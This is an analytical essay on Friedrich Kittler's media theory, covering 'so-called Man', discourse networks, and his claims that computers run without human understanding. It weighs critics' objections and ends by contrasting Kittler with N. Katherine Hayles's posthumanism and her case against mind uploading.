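# Friedrich Kittler on "so-called Man" and machines that run without human understanding

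## What Kittler meant by "so-called Man"

Friedrich Kittler (1943–2011) was a German literary scholar and media theorist. He grew up in Saxony, in East Germany, and moved to the West with his family at fifteen. He studied and then taught at the University of Freiburg, became a professor in Bochum, and in 1993 took a chair in media aesthetics and history at Humboldt University in Berlin. His best-known books are *Discourse Networks 1800/1900* (1985), which began as the thesis that qualified him to become a professor, and *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter* (1986). The obituary *Friedrich Adolf Kittler, 1943–2011* (Partington, 2012) divides his career into a literary stage, a stage on technical media such as the phonograph and film, and a last decade on music, mathematics and ancient Greece. Kittler made his argument about "so-called Man" mainly in the two books from the 1980s.

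"So-called Man" is Kittler's phrase for the human subject as philosophy and the humanities have usually pictured it, as a single mind that governs itself, has an inner life, and puts meaning into what it says and writes. Kittler held that this picture came out of particular ways of storing and passing on data, and that it lost its basis when those ways changed. He did not deny that people exist. In *Rethinking the Materiality of Technical Media*, a published dialogue with van den Oever, Geoffrey Winthrop-Young, who co-translated *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter*, calls the adjective "so-called" Kittler's trademark. Kittler also applied it to "soul", "subject" and "spirit", words which in his view let scholars talk about culture without mentioning media.

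### What he took from Foucault and Shannon

The idea goes back to the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who ended *The Order of Things* (1966) by wagering that man would disappear "like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea". By "man" he meant a figure that appeared in European thought at the end of the eighteenth century, not the human species. This figure has a double role, as the one who knows and as an object of scientific knowledge. Sutherland and Patsoura (2017), in *Michel Foucault, Friedrich Kittler, and the interminable half-life of "so-called man"*, trace the trouble with this double role back to Immanuel Kant. Kant had argued that an "I think" must be able to accompany all of a person's representations, since otherwise they would not belong to one mind, and he distinguished this condition of experience from anything that could be learned through experience. Later philosophers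 blurred the distinction by studying human beings as objects and then using the findings to say what any knowledge must be like, which is circular. Foucault called the end of this circular reasoning the "death of man".

Foucault declined to say what causes such changes. In 1970 he wrote that the usual explanations, including technology, struck him as mostly "more magical than effective". Kittler kept the idea of abrupt breaks between periods but argued that media cause them. He objected that Foucault, who had worked in libraries, had forgotten that writing is itself a communication medium with competitors, and that his analyses therefore stop just before sound recordings and film arrive. By Kittler's dating, man was already dead by about 1900, more than half a century before Foucault announced it.

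Kittler took a way of describing communication that leaves out meaning from Claude Shannon, the American engineer who founded information theory in 1948. Shannon treated a message as a selection from a set of possible messages. If a source picks message *i* with probability pᵢ, the average information per message is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measured in bits. A letter drawn at random from an alphabet of 26 therefore carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. A letter in a line of Goethe carries less, because German spelling and grammar make it partly predictable. The formula gives the same result whether or not anybody understands the line. Winthrop-Young points out that this appealed to Kittler as a reader of Foucault, because Foucault also considered each statement against everything that people could have said in its place and did not.

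Kittler took his three media functions, storing, transmitting and processing data, from the same engineering vocabulary. An archive stores data, the post transmits them, and a clerk processes them by sorting, copying and calculating. A *discourse network* is the set of technologies and institutions by which a culture selects, stores and processes the data that matter to it. The German word, *Aufschreibesystem*, means roughly "system of writing down", and Kittler borrowed it from Daniel Paul Schreber, a judge whose memoirs of mental illness describe how unseen powers wrote down his thoughts. In the foreword to the English edition of Kittler's *Discourse Networks, 1800/1900* (1985), David Wellbery stresses that these systems come first and set the framework within which something like "man" becomes possible, rather than being tools with which man produces his meanings.

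### Learning to read around 1800

Kittler's history begins in Germany around 1800, when writing was the only medium that could store a sequence of events in time. No device could record a voice or a body's movements, so anyone who wanted to preserve them had to put them into words, and readers had to imagine the sounds and pictures. Kittler thought that readers took these imagined sounds and pictures for another soul speaking to them through the page.

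For that to work, the letters had to become unnoticeable. The Bavarian school official Heinrich Stephani (1761–1850) taught children to read by the sounds that letters mark, and the new manuals on upbringing gave the job to mothers. Children learned the alphabet as sounds their mothers made, and the primers moved from the sound "ma" to "Mama". Later, when they read silently, they seemed to hear an inner voice. Philosophers of the period treated such a voice as the ground of the self. In Kittler's account, as Wellbery puts it, the voice comes from training children to coordinate their eyes, ears and vocal organs.

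Other institutions had the same effect. The Prussian legal code of 1794 gave authors copyright and required mothers to breastfeed. Reformed universities taught hermeneutics, the art of reading through the letters to what the author meant, and the state employed the graduates as teachers, jurists and officials. Kittler opens his book with the scene in Goethe's *Faust* where the scholar, translating the Gospel of John, rejects "In the beginning was the Word" and eventually replaces "Word" with "Act". Faust is looking behind the text for the mind that produced it. People schooled this way would have taken a unified inner self to be a fact of nature.

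### The break around 1880

Thomas Edison built the first phonograph in 1877. Within two decades the typewriter was in offices and film in theatres, and writing had lost its monopoly. Kittler argued that a writer has to turn a sound into symbols, so everything passes through what he called the "bottleneck of the signifier". A phonograph needle cuts a groove that follows the vibration itself, so it records coughs and street noise along with the words. Film records light in separate frames, which pass too quickly for the eye to notice, so the viewer sees continuous motion. The typewriter only breaks language visibly into a fixed stock of characters and spaces, but for Kittler that was enough to make writing look like a mechanical selection of marks.

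He then matched the machines to the three registers into which the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan divided mental life. The phonograph records the real, meaning whatever escapes symbols. Film goes with the imaginary, in which a person mistakes a set of fragments for a whole self. The typewriter goes with the symbolic, the order of differences between signs. Partington calls this Kittler's most audacious move and reports that such moves thrilled some readers and left others unconvinced. The analogy is ingenious but incomplete as an explanation, since three machines and three registers can correspond without one having caused the other.

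The physiology of the period gives Kittler stronger evidence. Paul Broca had linked the production of speech to one region of the brain, and doctors were describing patients who lost the ability to read, write or find words but kept other abilities. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured memory by reading series of nonsense syllables and counting how many readings he needed to learn them. The syllables had no author or meaning, so the experiment involved only a stock of symbols and a body that retained some of them, which is close to how Shannon later set up the problem of communication.

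Kittler concluded from this that Kant's "I think" had presumably accompanied only people's reading, and that in the laboratories "the unity of apperception disintegrated into a large number of subroutines". Apperception is Kant's term for the mind's awareness of its representations as its own, and a subroutine is a part of a computer program that does one job. Physiologists could locate these subroutines in different parts of the brain, and engineers could rebuild them in different machines.

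Evidence that speech, hearing and memory can fail separately shows that they are separate functions, but not that nothing unites them in a healthy person, who still hears and sees one speaker rather than two streams of data. Kant was also asking what makes a set of representations belong to one person, and a map of brain regions does not settle that. The laboratory evidence did undermine a weaker and more popular belief, that the mind is simple and has no parts.

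### An example: memory and the phonograph

*Memory and Phonograph*, a short 1880 essay by the French philosopher Jean-Marie Guyau that Kittler reprints in full, shows the shift from mind to machine as it happened. Earlier writers had compared the brain to a mechanical piano and a print shop. Guyau found these comparisons too static because they explain how a brain might hold an impression but not how the impression is revived. The phonograph explains both. A voice makes a point vibrate, the point engraves a furrow in metal, and when the point runs through the furrow again, the vibrations return as sound. Guyau suggested that impressions similarly carve invisible lines into brain cells, and that when a nerve current later meets a channel it has already used, the cells vibrate as they did the first time.

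Guyau also used the comparison to explain how a person tells a memory from a fresh perception. Cutting a new groove takes force because the material resists, while following an old one is easy. A memory therefore arrives with less intensity and more ease than a perception, and with links to other impressions. If someone turns the handle twice as fast, every frequency doubles and the tune rises by an octave. Guyau suggested that paying attention to a blurred recollection might work in a similar way, by raising the rate at which the cells vibrate until the image becomes clear.

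Guyau wrote that the phonograph's metal disk cannot hear itself, whereas in the brain movement somehow turns into consciousness, a change he called an eternal mystery. He therefore defined the brain as a perfected phonograph, "a conscious phonograph". Kittler rejected the word "conscious". According to a blog post on the chapter, *Kittler's "Phonograph" and Confounded Media* (2016), he argued that if attention amounts to a change of playback speed, there is no reason to marvel at attention or memory. He also argued that a conscious phonograph would be a worse one, because it would try to understand the random noises that an ordinary phonograph simply records.

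Kittler is right that a device that interpreted while it recorded would lose data. But Guyau wanted to explain remembering, and a person who remembers a song also recognizes it as a memory, which the disk can't do. Guyau offered no measurements of brain cells, and he said openly that an imperfect science has to begin with metaphors. His essay is good evidence that within three years of Edison's invention an educated person could describe memory as a mechanical process, but it is no evidence that memory is one. The comparisons of the brain to a print shop and a piano are also slight evidence against a sharp break around 1880, since people were already modelling the brain on the machines available to them.

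### Two readings of "fabrication"

In *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter*, Kittler wrote that once the separation of optics, acoustics and writing had broken the monopoly of print around 1880, "the fabrication of so-called Man became possible". Clarke (1999), in *Friedrich Kittler's Technosublime*, takes this to mean that media devices now simulate the activities that people had credited to the human spirit. The sentence has caused some confusion, and readers who come to it from Foucault will probably take "fabrication" to mean that discourse made up the human subject.

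The date supports Clarke's reading. In Kittler's chronology, schools, mothers and universities had produced the subject by about 1800, so what became possible in 1880 must be something else. The next step in the passage, where man's "essence escapes into apparatuses", also fits machines better than schoolbooks. Still, Kittler held both views, a historical thesis about where a concept came from and an engineering thesis that devices can perform functions such as remembering without a person. They need different evidence, and either could be true if the other were false. For example, the fact that a phonograph can store a voice does not settle whether Stephani's primers created the inner self.

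### What the evidence can show

Kittler's materials are unusual for a historian of technology. Alongside Guyau, he reprints "Primal Sound" (1919), an essay in which Rilke wonders what a phonograph needle would play if it ran along the seam of a human skull. He also reprints Salomo Friedlaender's comic story "Goethe Speaks into the Phonograph" (1916), whose inventor hopes to recover Goethe's voice from vibrations still moving in the poet's study. He mixes these texts with physiology, engineering detail and military history. Arms manufacturers made the first mass-produced typewriters, for instance, and early film cameras took their design from the machine gun.

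The stories record how new media struck people before they got used to them. Winthrop-Young defends them on these grounds, though he grants that nobody will learn how a phonograph works from Rilke. Physiology shows which mental functions scientists had learned to separate, and the devices show which of these engineers could reproduce. None of this establishes that the devices changed how people understood themselves. Kittler would have to rule out other causes, and Clarke names one that he mostly skips, the physics of energy. Friedlaender's idea of undying vibrations, for example, need not have come from the phonograph. In 1875, two years before Edison's machine, the British physicists Balfour Stewart and P. G. Tait were already suggesting that the ether, the invisible medium thought to carry light, might keep a memory of the past.

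The 1800 half of the history has a more serious, factual problem. Kittler described the discourse network of 1800 as a circuit in which women stood outside, supplying the input and receiving the output. Women inspire men to write, men write for and about women, other men comment on the results, and women read them and learn to be the sort of women who inspire men. Kittler conceded only that women wrote "from time to time". Winthrop-Young, who mostly admires Kittler, replies that many more women wrote than this suggests, though he gives no figure. He thinks Kittler mistook the later silence about these writers for their absence. He adds that Kittler's circuit describes the middle class, but Kittler presents it as describing the whole epoch.

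Kittler could reply that a discourse network selects data as well as storing them, so a century in which critics ignored women's books might itself be one of its effects. This would defend a claim about who got reviewed, taught and remembered, but not the bolder claim that the way children learned to read decided who could become an author, because many women learned in the same homes and wrote anyway. The idea of "so-called Man" depends on the bolder claim, since it is supposed to explain how a technique of reading produces a kind of person.

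### The objection that Kittler brings "man" back

Sutherland and Patsoura object on philosophical grounds. Foucault complained that modern thought derived the conditions of all knowledge from facts known by experience, and he held back from naming causes partly to avoid doing the same. Kittler, however, studied phonographs and typewriters as ordinary historical objects and then declared that media set the conditions for anything people can experience or know. Since he also knew about the phonograph through experience, he repeated the circular reasoning that Foucault called "man", with media in place of the mind. They add that Foucault came to think that nobody can fully describe the archive from within which they speak, whereas Kittler wrote as if he could see the media conditions of his own time.

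Sutherland and Patsoura also complain that man remains the point of Kittler's whole theory, as a universal subject who is present by being absent. In their reading, Kittler sorted media by functions he had fixed in advance (storage, transmission, processing), and media interested him because they produce the illusion of a unified self. They also point to his lectures on optical media, where he conceded that the history of technology matters to people, since human beings are animals without a fixed nature.

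The charge of circularity holds against Kittler's most sweeping claims but has much less force against a modest version of his argument. The claim that silent reading encouraged Germans around 1800 to believe in an inner voice is an ordinary causal claim about a belief, and it doesn't require a theory of all possible experience. The complaint about purpose seems weaker. A historian can explain why people believed in witches without sharing the belief, and Kittler can treat man the same way. The objections do still reveal a limit on how inhuman his theory is. Kittler chose phonograph, film and typewriter because they took over hearing, seeing and writing, so his list of important media follows the human senses even where his conclusions dismiss them.

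### Is this technological determinism?

*Gramophone, Film, Typewriter* opens with the words "media determine our situation", and critics have faulted Kittler for them ever since. In the *Introduction* to a journal issue on Kittler, Fliethmann (2011) repeats Winthrop-Young's remark that readers in both Germany and the English-speaking world have made him the "grand bogeyman of technological determinism". Technological determinism is the view that technology drives social change and people merely adapt.

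Winthrop-Young's defence is angry and partly persuasive. He considers the accusation of determinism intellectually dishonest because it treats determinism as a moral failing and then gives critics an excuse to stop reading. The accusation goes back to the 1920s, when opponents reused their arguments against Marx's supposed economic determinism to attack theories of technology. In the process, "technology" came to mean only big machines with levers and blinking lights. He also observes that much of the supposed manifesto of determinism is about literature and how writers imagined the new machines.

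All this rules out the label but leaves open what causes what. Winthrop-Young himself raised the question in a book on Kittler that Sutherland and Patsoura quote: if ways of thinking change because media change, why do media change? Kittler's usual answer was war. Partington describes it as the engine of his media histories, with civilian uses as incidental misuses of military equipment. War explains radio and the computer better than it explains the phonograph, which Edison developed in peacetime while working on the telegraph and telephone. Kittler had other explanations too. Connor, in *Scilicet*, lists him among the commentators who connect new media with sensory loss: Edison was hard of hearing, and makers sold early typewriters to the blind. Both explanations still rely on human causes one step further back, since people needed and bought the devices, and governments decide to fight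 wars and pay engineers.

Kittler's own account of 1800 fits the determinist slogan badly. Printing was about three and a half centuries old by then, and no new machine for storing data appeared. The changes were in how children learned their letters, how the law treated authors, and whom the state hired. His definition of a discourse network covers these changes because it includes institutions, which the slogan leaves out. On the evidence he gives, media limited what people could record, and schools and states strongly influenced what people did within those limits.

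Wellbery asks how the English history of teaching compares with the German, a comparison that could test this further. England had printed books and Romantic poets with a strong sense of the inner self. If England had nothing like Stephani's method and the mothers' primers, Kittler's account of where that self came from would be in doubt. If he then attributed it to print alone, he would have to explain why the effect took more than three hundred years to appear.

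## Why Kittler thought computers could run without human understanding

The discourse network of 1800 depended on the work of mothers, clerks and readers. Kittler thought the computer ended this arrangement by taking over the last job that still needed a person, deciding what should happen to the data next. He made the historical part of the argument in the essay *The History of Communication Media* (1993, published in English in 1996). The technical part is in *There Is No Software* (1992), where he follows a word-processing program down to the electricity in the chip.

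### From the telegraph clerk to the computer

The history essay begins by describing communication in an engineer's terms, with messages as commands that somebody is supposed to react to, people as addresses, and goods as data that people exchange. These terms match Kittler's three media functions, because storage works on data, transmission needs addresses, and processing carries out commands. The essay therefore treats people as places where messages arrive, and leaves out from the start what they make of those messages.

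Kittler dated the end of media history to the moment when machines could control the processing of commands as well as store and send data. Earlier systems left the processing to people. The Roman imperial post had overnight stations about 40 kilometres apart and moved written orders quickly, but an official at the far end had to read each order and act on it. In the 1790s Claude Chappe's optical telegraph used 98 signs, and a person at each station had to watch for each sign and repeat it. The electric telegraph got rid of these relay stations and cut the signs to dots, dashes and pauses, but it still needed clerks at both ends to encode and decode messages and decide where to send them next.

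Recording machines left a similar gap. A gramophone stored sound and a camera stored pictures, but they had no common standard, so film editors and sound engineers had to join the results by hand. Digital technology supplies the standard by turning every signal into numbers. If a signal contains no frequency above *f*, a machine can reconstruct it from more than 2*f* measurements a second. People hear up to roughly 20,000 vibrations a second, so a little over 40,000 measurements a second is enough for music. Kittler remarked that the sound engineer was no longer needed.

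The idea behind this machine came from the British mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an imaginary device with an endless paper tape, a head that reads, writes or erases one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. The machine's current state and the symbol it reads determine which rule applies, and the rule determines what the head writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next. The tape stores data, the head processes them, and movement along the tape brings the head to the next address. Turing also showed that one such machine can imitate any other by reading the other's rule table from its own tape. Kittler inferred that no later medium could surpass the computer in kind, only in speed and size.

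Kittler also wrote that Turing's machine equals any mathematician, which is more than Turing proved. Turing gave strong reasons to think that the machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure a person could follow, and in the same paper he proved that some problems have no such procedure.

John von Neumann's design of 1945 turned the idea into a practical layout. A processor carries out commands, a memory holds data and programs, and a bus, a shared set of wires, moves commands, data and addresses between them. The three parts match processing, storage and transmission. Kittler thought the most important feature was that commands, data and addresses are all binary numbers. A program can therefore work on other programs, and it can contain a conditional jump, such as "if this number is zero, continue at address 40, otherwise at address 12".

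A conditional jump lets a computer do the work of a telegraph clerk at a railway station. The clerk reads that the line ahead is blocked and sends an order to hold the next train. A computer can compare an incoming number with a stored one and change the signal without anyone reading the message. The result is a closed circuit, a system in which machines store, transmit and process data with no human step between these operations.

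### Strategic escalation

The essay then makes the much larger claim that new media respond to other media. Writers from Freud to the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan had instead explained technology as an extension of human limbs, senses and finally intelligence. In Kittler's last sentence, communication technologies have outdone each other "without reference to the individual or to mankind", until an artificial intelligence begins intercepting other possible intelligences in space. The English translation uses "overhauled" for "outdone", which most readers will take to mean repaired. The German word is *überholt*, quoted by Heilmann and Schröter (2024) in *Friedrich A. Kittler*, and here it means overtaken.

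This view rests on what Kittler called strategic escalation. Shannon had borrowed from the analysis of ciphers to work out how much information gets through a noisy channel. Kittler inferred that interference can only be understood as the work of a hostile intelligence, and that media history is therefore a series of military moves. In his account, engineers developed valve radio to break empires' monopoly on undersea cables. Radio then made the German blitzkrieg possible, but the enemy could listen in, so the Germans enciphered their traffic and the British built computers to read it.

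The sequence is plausible for the 1940s, but the inference from Shannon is weak. The same mathematics can describe a thunderstorm, which has no strategy, as well as an enemy code clerk.

Heilmann and Schröter keep Kittler's idea of escalation but leave out war. They repeat one of his peaceful examples, that European and North American television ran at 50 and 60 pictures a second because the local mains supply ran at those frequencies, not because of viewers' eyes. They explain the recent boom in machine learning in a similar way. Networked computers produced more data than people could deal with, and that data made it possible to train programs that could. They also count market competition as a cause, which makes the aims of buyers and sellers part of the explanation again.

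Kittler later doubted that history had ended with Turing, and said in a 2007 interview that quantum computing had shown otherwise. He may have conceded more than he needed to. As far as anyone knows, a quantum computer can solve some problems much faster than an ordinary one, but it can't compute anything that a Turing machine couldn't eventually compute.

### From WordPerfect to voltages

Kittler wrote *There Is No Software* as a user of Microsoft DOS, which he considered the most stupid operating system. To start the word processor WordPerfect, he typed "WP" and pressed Enter. The full name was useful only for advertising, since DOS could not read file names longer than eight letters. DOS found the file, determined where in memory it should go, copied it there and handed over control to WordPerfect, which then seemed to command the machine. DOS relied in turn on the BIOS, a set of basic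 input and output routines, and the routines that start the whole system were stored permanently in silicon. All these routines consist of single machine instructions, which reduce to differences in voltage.

Kittler therefore concluded that software does not exist independently of a machine. He thought companies had good reason to pretend it did, because they could sell it. Each layer hides the one beneath, and he compared this to the one-way functions of cryptography, which are easy to compute and very hard to reverse. He also cited a 1985 decision in which Germany's high court treated programs as material things because none could run without electrical charges in a circuit. That reasoning shows that software needs hardware, but not that software is nothing more than hardware.

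Kittler's best example comes from chip design. In the early 1970s, Intel's engineers drew the layout of the company's first microprocessor, the 4004, by hand on some dozen square metres of paper, showing about 2,000 transistors and their connections. Machines then shrank the drawing and wrote it into silicon. Later chips had too many parts to draw by hand, so engineers designed them on computers that ran on earlier chips. Kittler suggested that the 4004 drawing may have been the last historical act of writing. In his view, people have since typed on machines whose circuits are tiny inscriptions that read and write by themselves, and "we simply do not know what our writing does".

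Much depends on who "we" are. Most people who typed on a DOS machine had no idea what happened inside it. Intel's engineers knew about the transistors and Microsoft's programmers knew about DOS, though perhaps none of them could have described the whole computer in detail. Kittler, a literary scholar, understood much of how it worked and wrote programs himself. *Friedrich Kittler's Digital Legacy* (Holl, 2017) discusses how to preserve the old computers and hard drives he left to the German Literature Archive in Marbach. Kittler's evidence suggests that the knowledge is spread among specialists, not that nobody has it.

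### Four claims in one

Kittler's essays conflate four ways a machine might run without people. It might run without human handling, so that nobody carries out a step between input and output. It might run without human understanding, so that nobody needs to know how it works or what its data mean. It might run without human upkeep, with nobody making the chips, supplying the electricity or replacing worn parts. Or it might run without human purposes, so that its operations serve nobody's ends. A pocket calculator needs no handling while it finds a square root, and few owners could explain its method, but people had to build it and the user wanted the answer.

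The essays strongly support the claim about handling, because the stored program and the conditional jump let a computer run without human handling. They also support part of the claim about understanding. Kittler quotes the logician Stephen Kleene on formal theories, in which a person can tell from the shape of the symbols alone which strings are sentences and which follow from which. A machine that works by such rules can carry out every step correctly even if nobody knows what the symbols refer to. The essays leave open whether anyone must understand the machine in order to build it.

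Kittler's only evidence that computers could maintain themselves is that engineers use existing chips to design new ones. In a 1989 essay that Heilmann and Schröter quote, he wrote that computers were taking over their own reproduction. But designing a chip's layout is only one stage in making it, and people still ran the factories and power stations.

Kittler gives even less support for the claim about purposes. He introduces the artificial intelligence that listens for other minds in space in the last sentence of the history essay, and never says why it would want to listen. His premise of strategic escalation even counts against the claim, because strategy requires opponents who are trying to win something.

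### The missing programmer

In *The Other Software*, Chandler McWilliams objects that Kittler's focus on hardware removes the human "user / operator / writer". McWilliams develops the objection in an article for *DAC09* (2012), a collection edited by Aceti and Penny. Programmers can write the same program in several languages, and each version will produce different voltages. If there were only voltages, it would be hard to say what the versions have in common. The languages differ mostly in how they let people think about a problem. A programmer who can predict what a line of code will do has in effect already run it, slowly, in their head. Variable names matter a great deal to the next person who reads the code, even though they make no difference to the machine.

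McWilliams also defends the layers that Kittler regarded as concealment. A driver needs to know that the long pedal makes the car go, but not whether the engine burns petrol. Hiding such detail lets people build systems too large for one person to keep in mind. Even 1 and 0 are abstractions, since a circuit treats roughly the top third of a voltage range as 1 and the bottom third as 0, and leaves the middle undefined. Engineers chose those bands, so Kittler's descent through these layers doesn't reach a level free of human decisions.

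This is a good reply to the claim that software doesn't exist. It is a weaker reply to the claim about the closed circuit, because a program can run for years after its author has forgotten it, and the driver in McWilliams's example operates a machine without understanding it. The media theorist Wendy Chun gives another reason not to overstate the programmer's role. Public Seminar's *wendy chun on software and the machine* (2015) quotes her argument that the software trade taught people to treat code as the source of action, as if writing a command were the same as carrying it out. One side effect was a fantasy of the all-powerful programmer, when in practice many coders may have to follow rules themselves.

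McWilliams's objection is strongest when it concerns purposes. A virus that wrecks an economy, a simulation that helps cure a disease and a game of Minesweeper are all voltages in silicon, but to explain why the virus is a crime, we have to mention what people wanted and what happened to them.

### Errors and the price of programmability

Clarke thinks Kittler overrated the machine. In *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter*, Kittler contrasted the "hypothetical determinism" of older physics with the "factual predictability of finite-state machines". Clarke replies with a 1948 lecture by von Neumann. Digital machines give perfect results only while every component stays within its tolerance, and even then they lack the infinitely many digits that exact calculation can require. Rounding errors can grow quickly. Under the rule x → 4x(1 − x), a standard example from chaos theory, a small error roughly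 doubles at each step, so a computer working with 16 decimal digits has no reliable digits left after about fifty steps.

The computer keeps producing numbers after that point, and it will produce the same wrong ones if someone runs the program again. Clarke's objection therefore does little to weaken the claim that machines can run by themselves. But since a wrong answer is a problem only for someone who needed the right one, the objection counts more against the idea that machines could do without human purposes.

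By 1992 Kittler had come to accept much of this. *There Is No Software* quotes Brosl Hasslacher of Los Alamos National Laboratory, who explained that programmers must divide continuous nature into pieces before a computer can process it, and that this produces an artificial miniature world partly shaped by the machine. Kittler did not always understand the mathematics. In a footnote, he could not see how Turing could call π computable and also say that the computable numbers are countable, meaning that one can list them in order. The two statements are compatible because a finite program can produce the digits of π one after another, and one can list all the finite programs.

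He then took an idea from the computer scientist Michael Conrad, who argued that programmable machines waste most of the ways their switches could interact. A programmer has to know what each switch will do, so engineers must isolate the switches from one another. In a fully connected physical system, the number of possible interactions grows with the square of the number of parts, so ten times as many parts allow about a hundred times as many interactions. Kittler reports that the upper limit for programmable machines grows only with the square root. He concluded that only non-programmable machines could keep up with the complexity of "waves or beings".

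The book version of the essay adds a passage here. Kittler called such machines "badly needed" and granted that some of his listeners might recognize in them "the familiar face of man", to which he answered "Maybe". He then noted that silicon chips already contain electron diffusion and quantum tunnelling, which engineers treat as faults. The concession is still large for Kittler, because living beings are among his examples of what programmable computers can't match.

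McWilliams describes an experiment by Adrian Thompson that suggests what such a machine would be like. Thompson took a chip with rewirable circuits and used a form of artificial evolution to find a configuration that could tell two audible tones apart. The successful circuit exploited irregularities in that particular chip, and Thompson said that normal design principles could not have produced it. This is better evidence for Kittler than the word processor was, because even Thompson, who set up the process, had not designed the solution. He had, however, chosen the task and decided what counted as success.

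### The late Kittler and the feedback loop

Kittler's late work on ancient Greece also draws a good deal on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. The article *"Alle Apparate abschalten." Conceiving Love and Technology with Heidegger and Kittler* quotes Stephen Sale as saying that Kittler's allegiance to Heidegger became "increasingly overt" towards the end. The Greeks interested Kittler partly because their letters also served as numbers and musical notes. He saw binary code as the second universal medium in history, after the Greek alphabet.

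Kittler (2009), in *Towards an Ontology of Media*, argued that philosophers since Aristotle had explained things as matter with a form, like bronze in the shape of a god, and so had neglected whatever lies between things and connects them. According to Phillips (2017), in *The End of Ontology and the Future of Media Theory*, Kittler saw this split between form and matter as the fatal error of classical ontology, the study of what exists. Kittler proposed replacing form and matter, at least for the time being, with commands, addresses and data, which pass along von Neumann's bus. He added that he or his successors would withdraw the paper if quantum computers ever replaced silicon ones.

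People have a place in this late version. Explaining Heidegger, Kittler wrote that computer technology and man are inseparably linked by "an endless feedback loop". In *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter*, he had imagined that once all media shared a digital base, knowledge would circulate in an endless loop that no longer needed to connect people with machines. Clarke summed up that book's effect as so-called Man vanishing into "infinite media loops". The two accounts conflict, because if people are one side of a feedback loop, what they do affects the machines, and the machines do not form a closed circuit.

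The later picture doesn't put people in charge either. Kittler criticized the early Heidegger for attributing the invention of radio to a human tendency to reduce distances, and said he should not have attributed it to man at all. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), a paper on AI and office work, discusses people having to verify what a machine has produced. On the strictest reading of Kittler, the technology would redefine what counts as human judgment, so this checking would not be a human responsibility that survives it. In the paper's view, media conditions form human agency but don't account for all of it. That position is compatible with the feedback loop of 2009, but not with the closed loop of 1986, which leaves people nothing to check.

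## How N. Katherine Hayles's posthumanism differs from Kittler's

The feedback loop in Kittler's late essay resembles an account of people and machines that N. Katherine Hayles had been developing since the 1990s. Hayles is an American literary scholar who worked as a research chemist before taking a doctorate in English. Her book *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) brought the word "posthuman" into general use in the humanities. She used it to mean "the end of a certain conception of the human", not human extinction.

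She had in mind the liberal subject, an individual with free will who governs their own life and owns their body much as they own property. Hayles thought this description had fitted, at best, the few people with enough wealth, power and leisure to see themselves that way. Cecchetto (2013), in *N. Katherine Hayles and Humanist Technological Posthumanism*, picks out her related argument that liberal thinkers could present this subject as universal only because they did not identify it with any particular body, so that sex and race seemed irrelevant to it.

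Kittler's so-called Man is mainly a reader who hears an inner voice and looks for a mind behind the text, whereas Hayles's liberal subject comes from political theory and is mainly someone who makes choices. The two scholars also date the end of their figures about a century apart. Kittler thought man was dead by about 1900, while Hayles, in an interview published by Pötzsch and Hayles (2014), said she saw a new way of thinking about human beings emerge in the 1980s and 1990s. Both describe what theorists and engineers came to think more than what everybody thought, and courts and elections still rest on the assumption that individuals choose.

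### How information lost its body

Hayles's historical evidence comes mostly from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Shannon, von Neumann, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and others discussed it at the Macy conferences of the 1940s and 1950s. Shannon's measure of information attracted Kittler because it leaves out meaning. Hayles noticed that it also leaves out whatever carries the message, since a line of Goethe contains the same number of bits in ink as in electrical pulses. From there, she wrote, it was a small step to imagining information as "a kind of bodiless fluid" that could move between materials without losing anything.

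At the conferences, the British physicist Donald MacKay argued for an alternative theory of information that included the change a message makes in whoever receives it. Engineers could measure Shannon's quantity, but they had no good way to measure MacKay's.

Hayles is right that it was a mistake to treat information as if it needed no physical medium. Twenty pounds is the same sum in coins, notes or a bank's records, but it has to be in one of them. Shannon didn't make this mistake, because much of his theory is about physical channels and the noise in them. Hayles's history is therefore better evidence about how other people used his theory than about the theory itself.

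She divides the later history into three periods. Until about 1960, researchers mainly asked how a system keeps itself stable. From 1960 to 1980 the leading figure was the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana, who argued that each organism constructs its world through its own organization. A frog's visual system, for example, responds strongly to small moving things and hardly at all to a fly that keeps still. From the 1980s, researchers became interested in behaviour that nobody could predict from a system's parts, including programs that imitate evolution. The middle period matters most to her case because bodies came back into the theory and the disembodied view lost ground, which shows that its success was not inevitable.

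Hayles opens the book with the imitation game Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and tries to tell the man from the woman or, in the other version, the human from the machine. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges considered the first version a red herring. Hayles replied that Turing set out the two versions in parallel and never said gender was a counterexample. In both versions, the game separates a player's actual body from the body the judge imagines from the words.

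Hayles overstates what Turing claimed, since he offered the imitation game as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think, not as proof that they can. But he did want to separate intellectual from physical abilities, so her main point about the missing body still holds. She also tells the reader who sits down at the terminal that "you have already become posthuman", but that standard would also include people who exchanged letters with strangers in 1800.

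Like Kittler, Hayles relies a good deal on fiction. She discusses Bernard Wolfe's novel *Limbo* (1952), in which men have their limbs amputated and replaced with artificial ones in the hope of ending war. She also reads Philip K. Dick's novels of the 1960s and Richard Powers's *Galatea 2.2*, in which a novelist trains a neural network to discuss literature. These books are evidence of what cybernetics suggested to people outside the laboratory, but they can't settle whether a mind needs a body.

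### Her objection to uploading

Hayles began *How We Became Posthuman* after reading the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined a surgeon moving a person's mind into a computer. She recalls wondering how anyone could think that consciousness "in an entirely different medium would remain unchanged". She then found that Wiener had suggested in the 1950s that telegraphing a human being was theoretically possible.

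In a discussion with Pötzsch, Hayles gave two reasons for rejecting the idea of uploading a person. The first is complexity. Neural networks model the connections between brain cells but leave out hormones and the glands that release them, and she was certain that nobody would upload a person within fifty years. The second is embodiment. A mind that sees, hears and feels through a different body would think differently.

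The argument from complexity could fail if engineers one day simulate hormones as well. The argument from embodiment is harder to answer, but it proves less than Hayles wants. It gives good reason to expect that an uploaded mind would change, perhaps a great deal. But people who lose their sight or the use of their limbs also change, and nobody concludes that they have stopped existing. A defender of uploading would have to explain how much change a person can survive. Moravec avoids this question by having the patient in his scenario wake up exactly the same.

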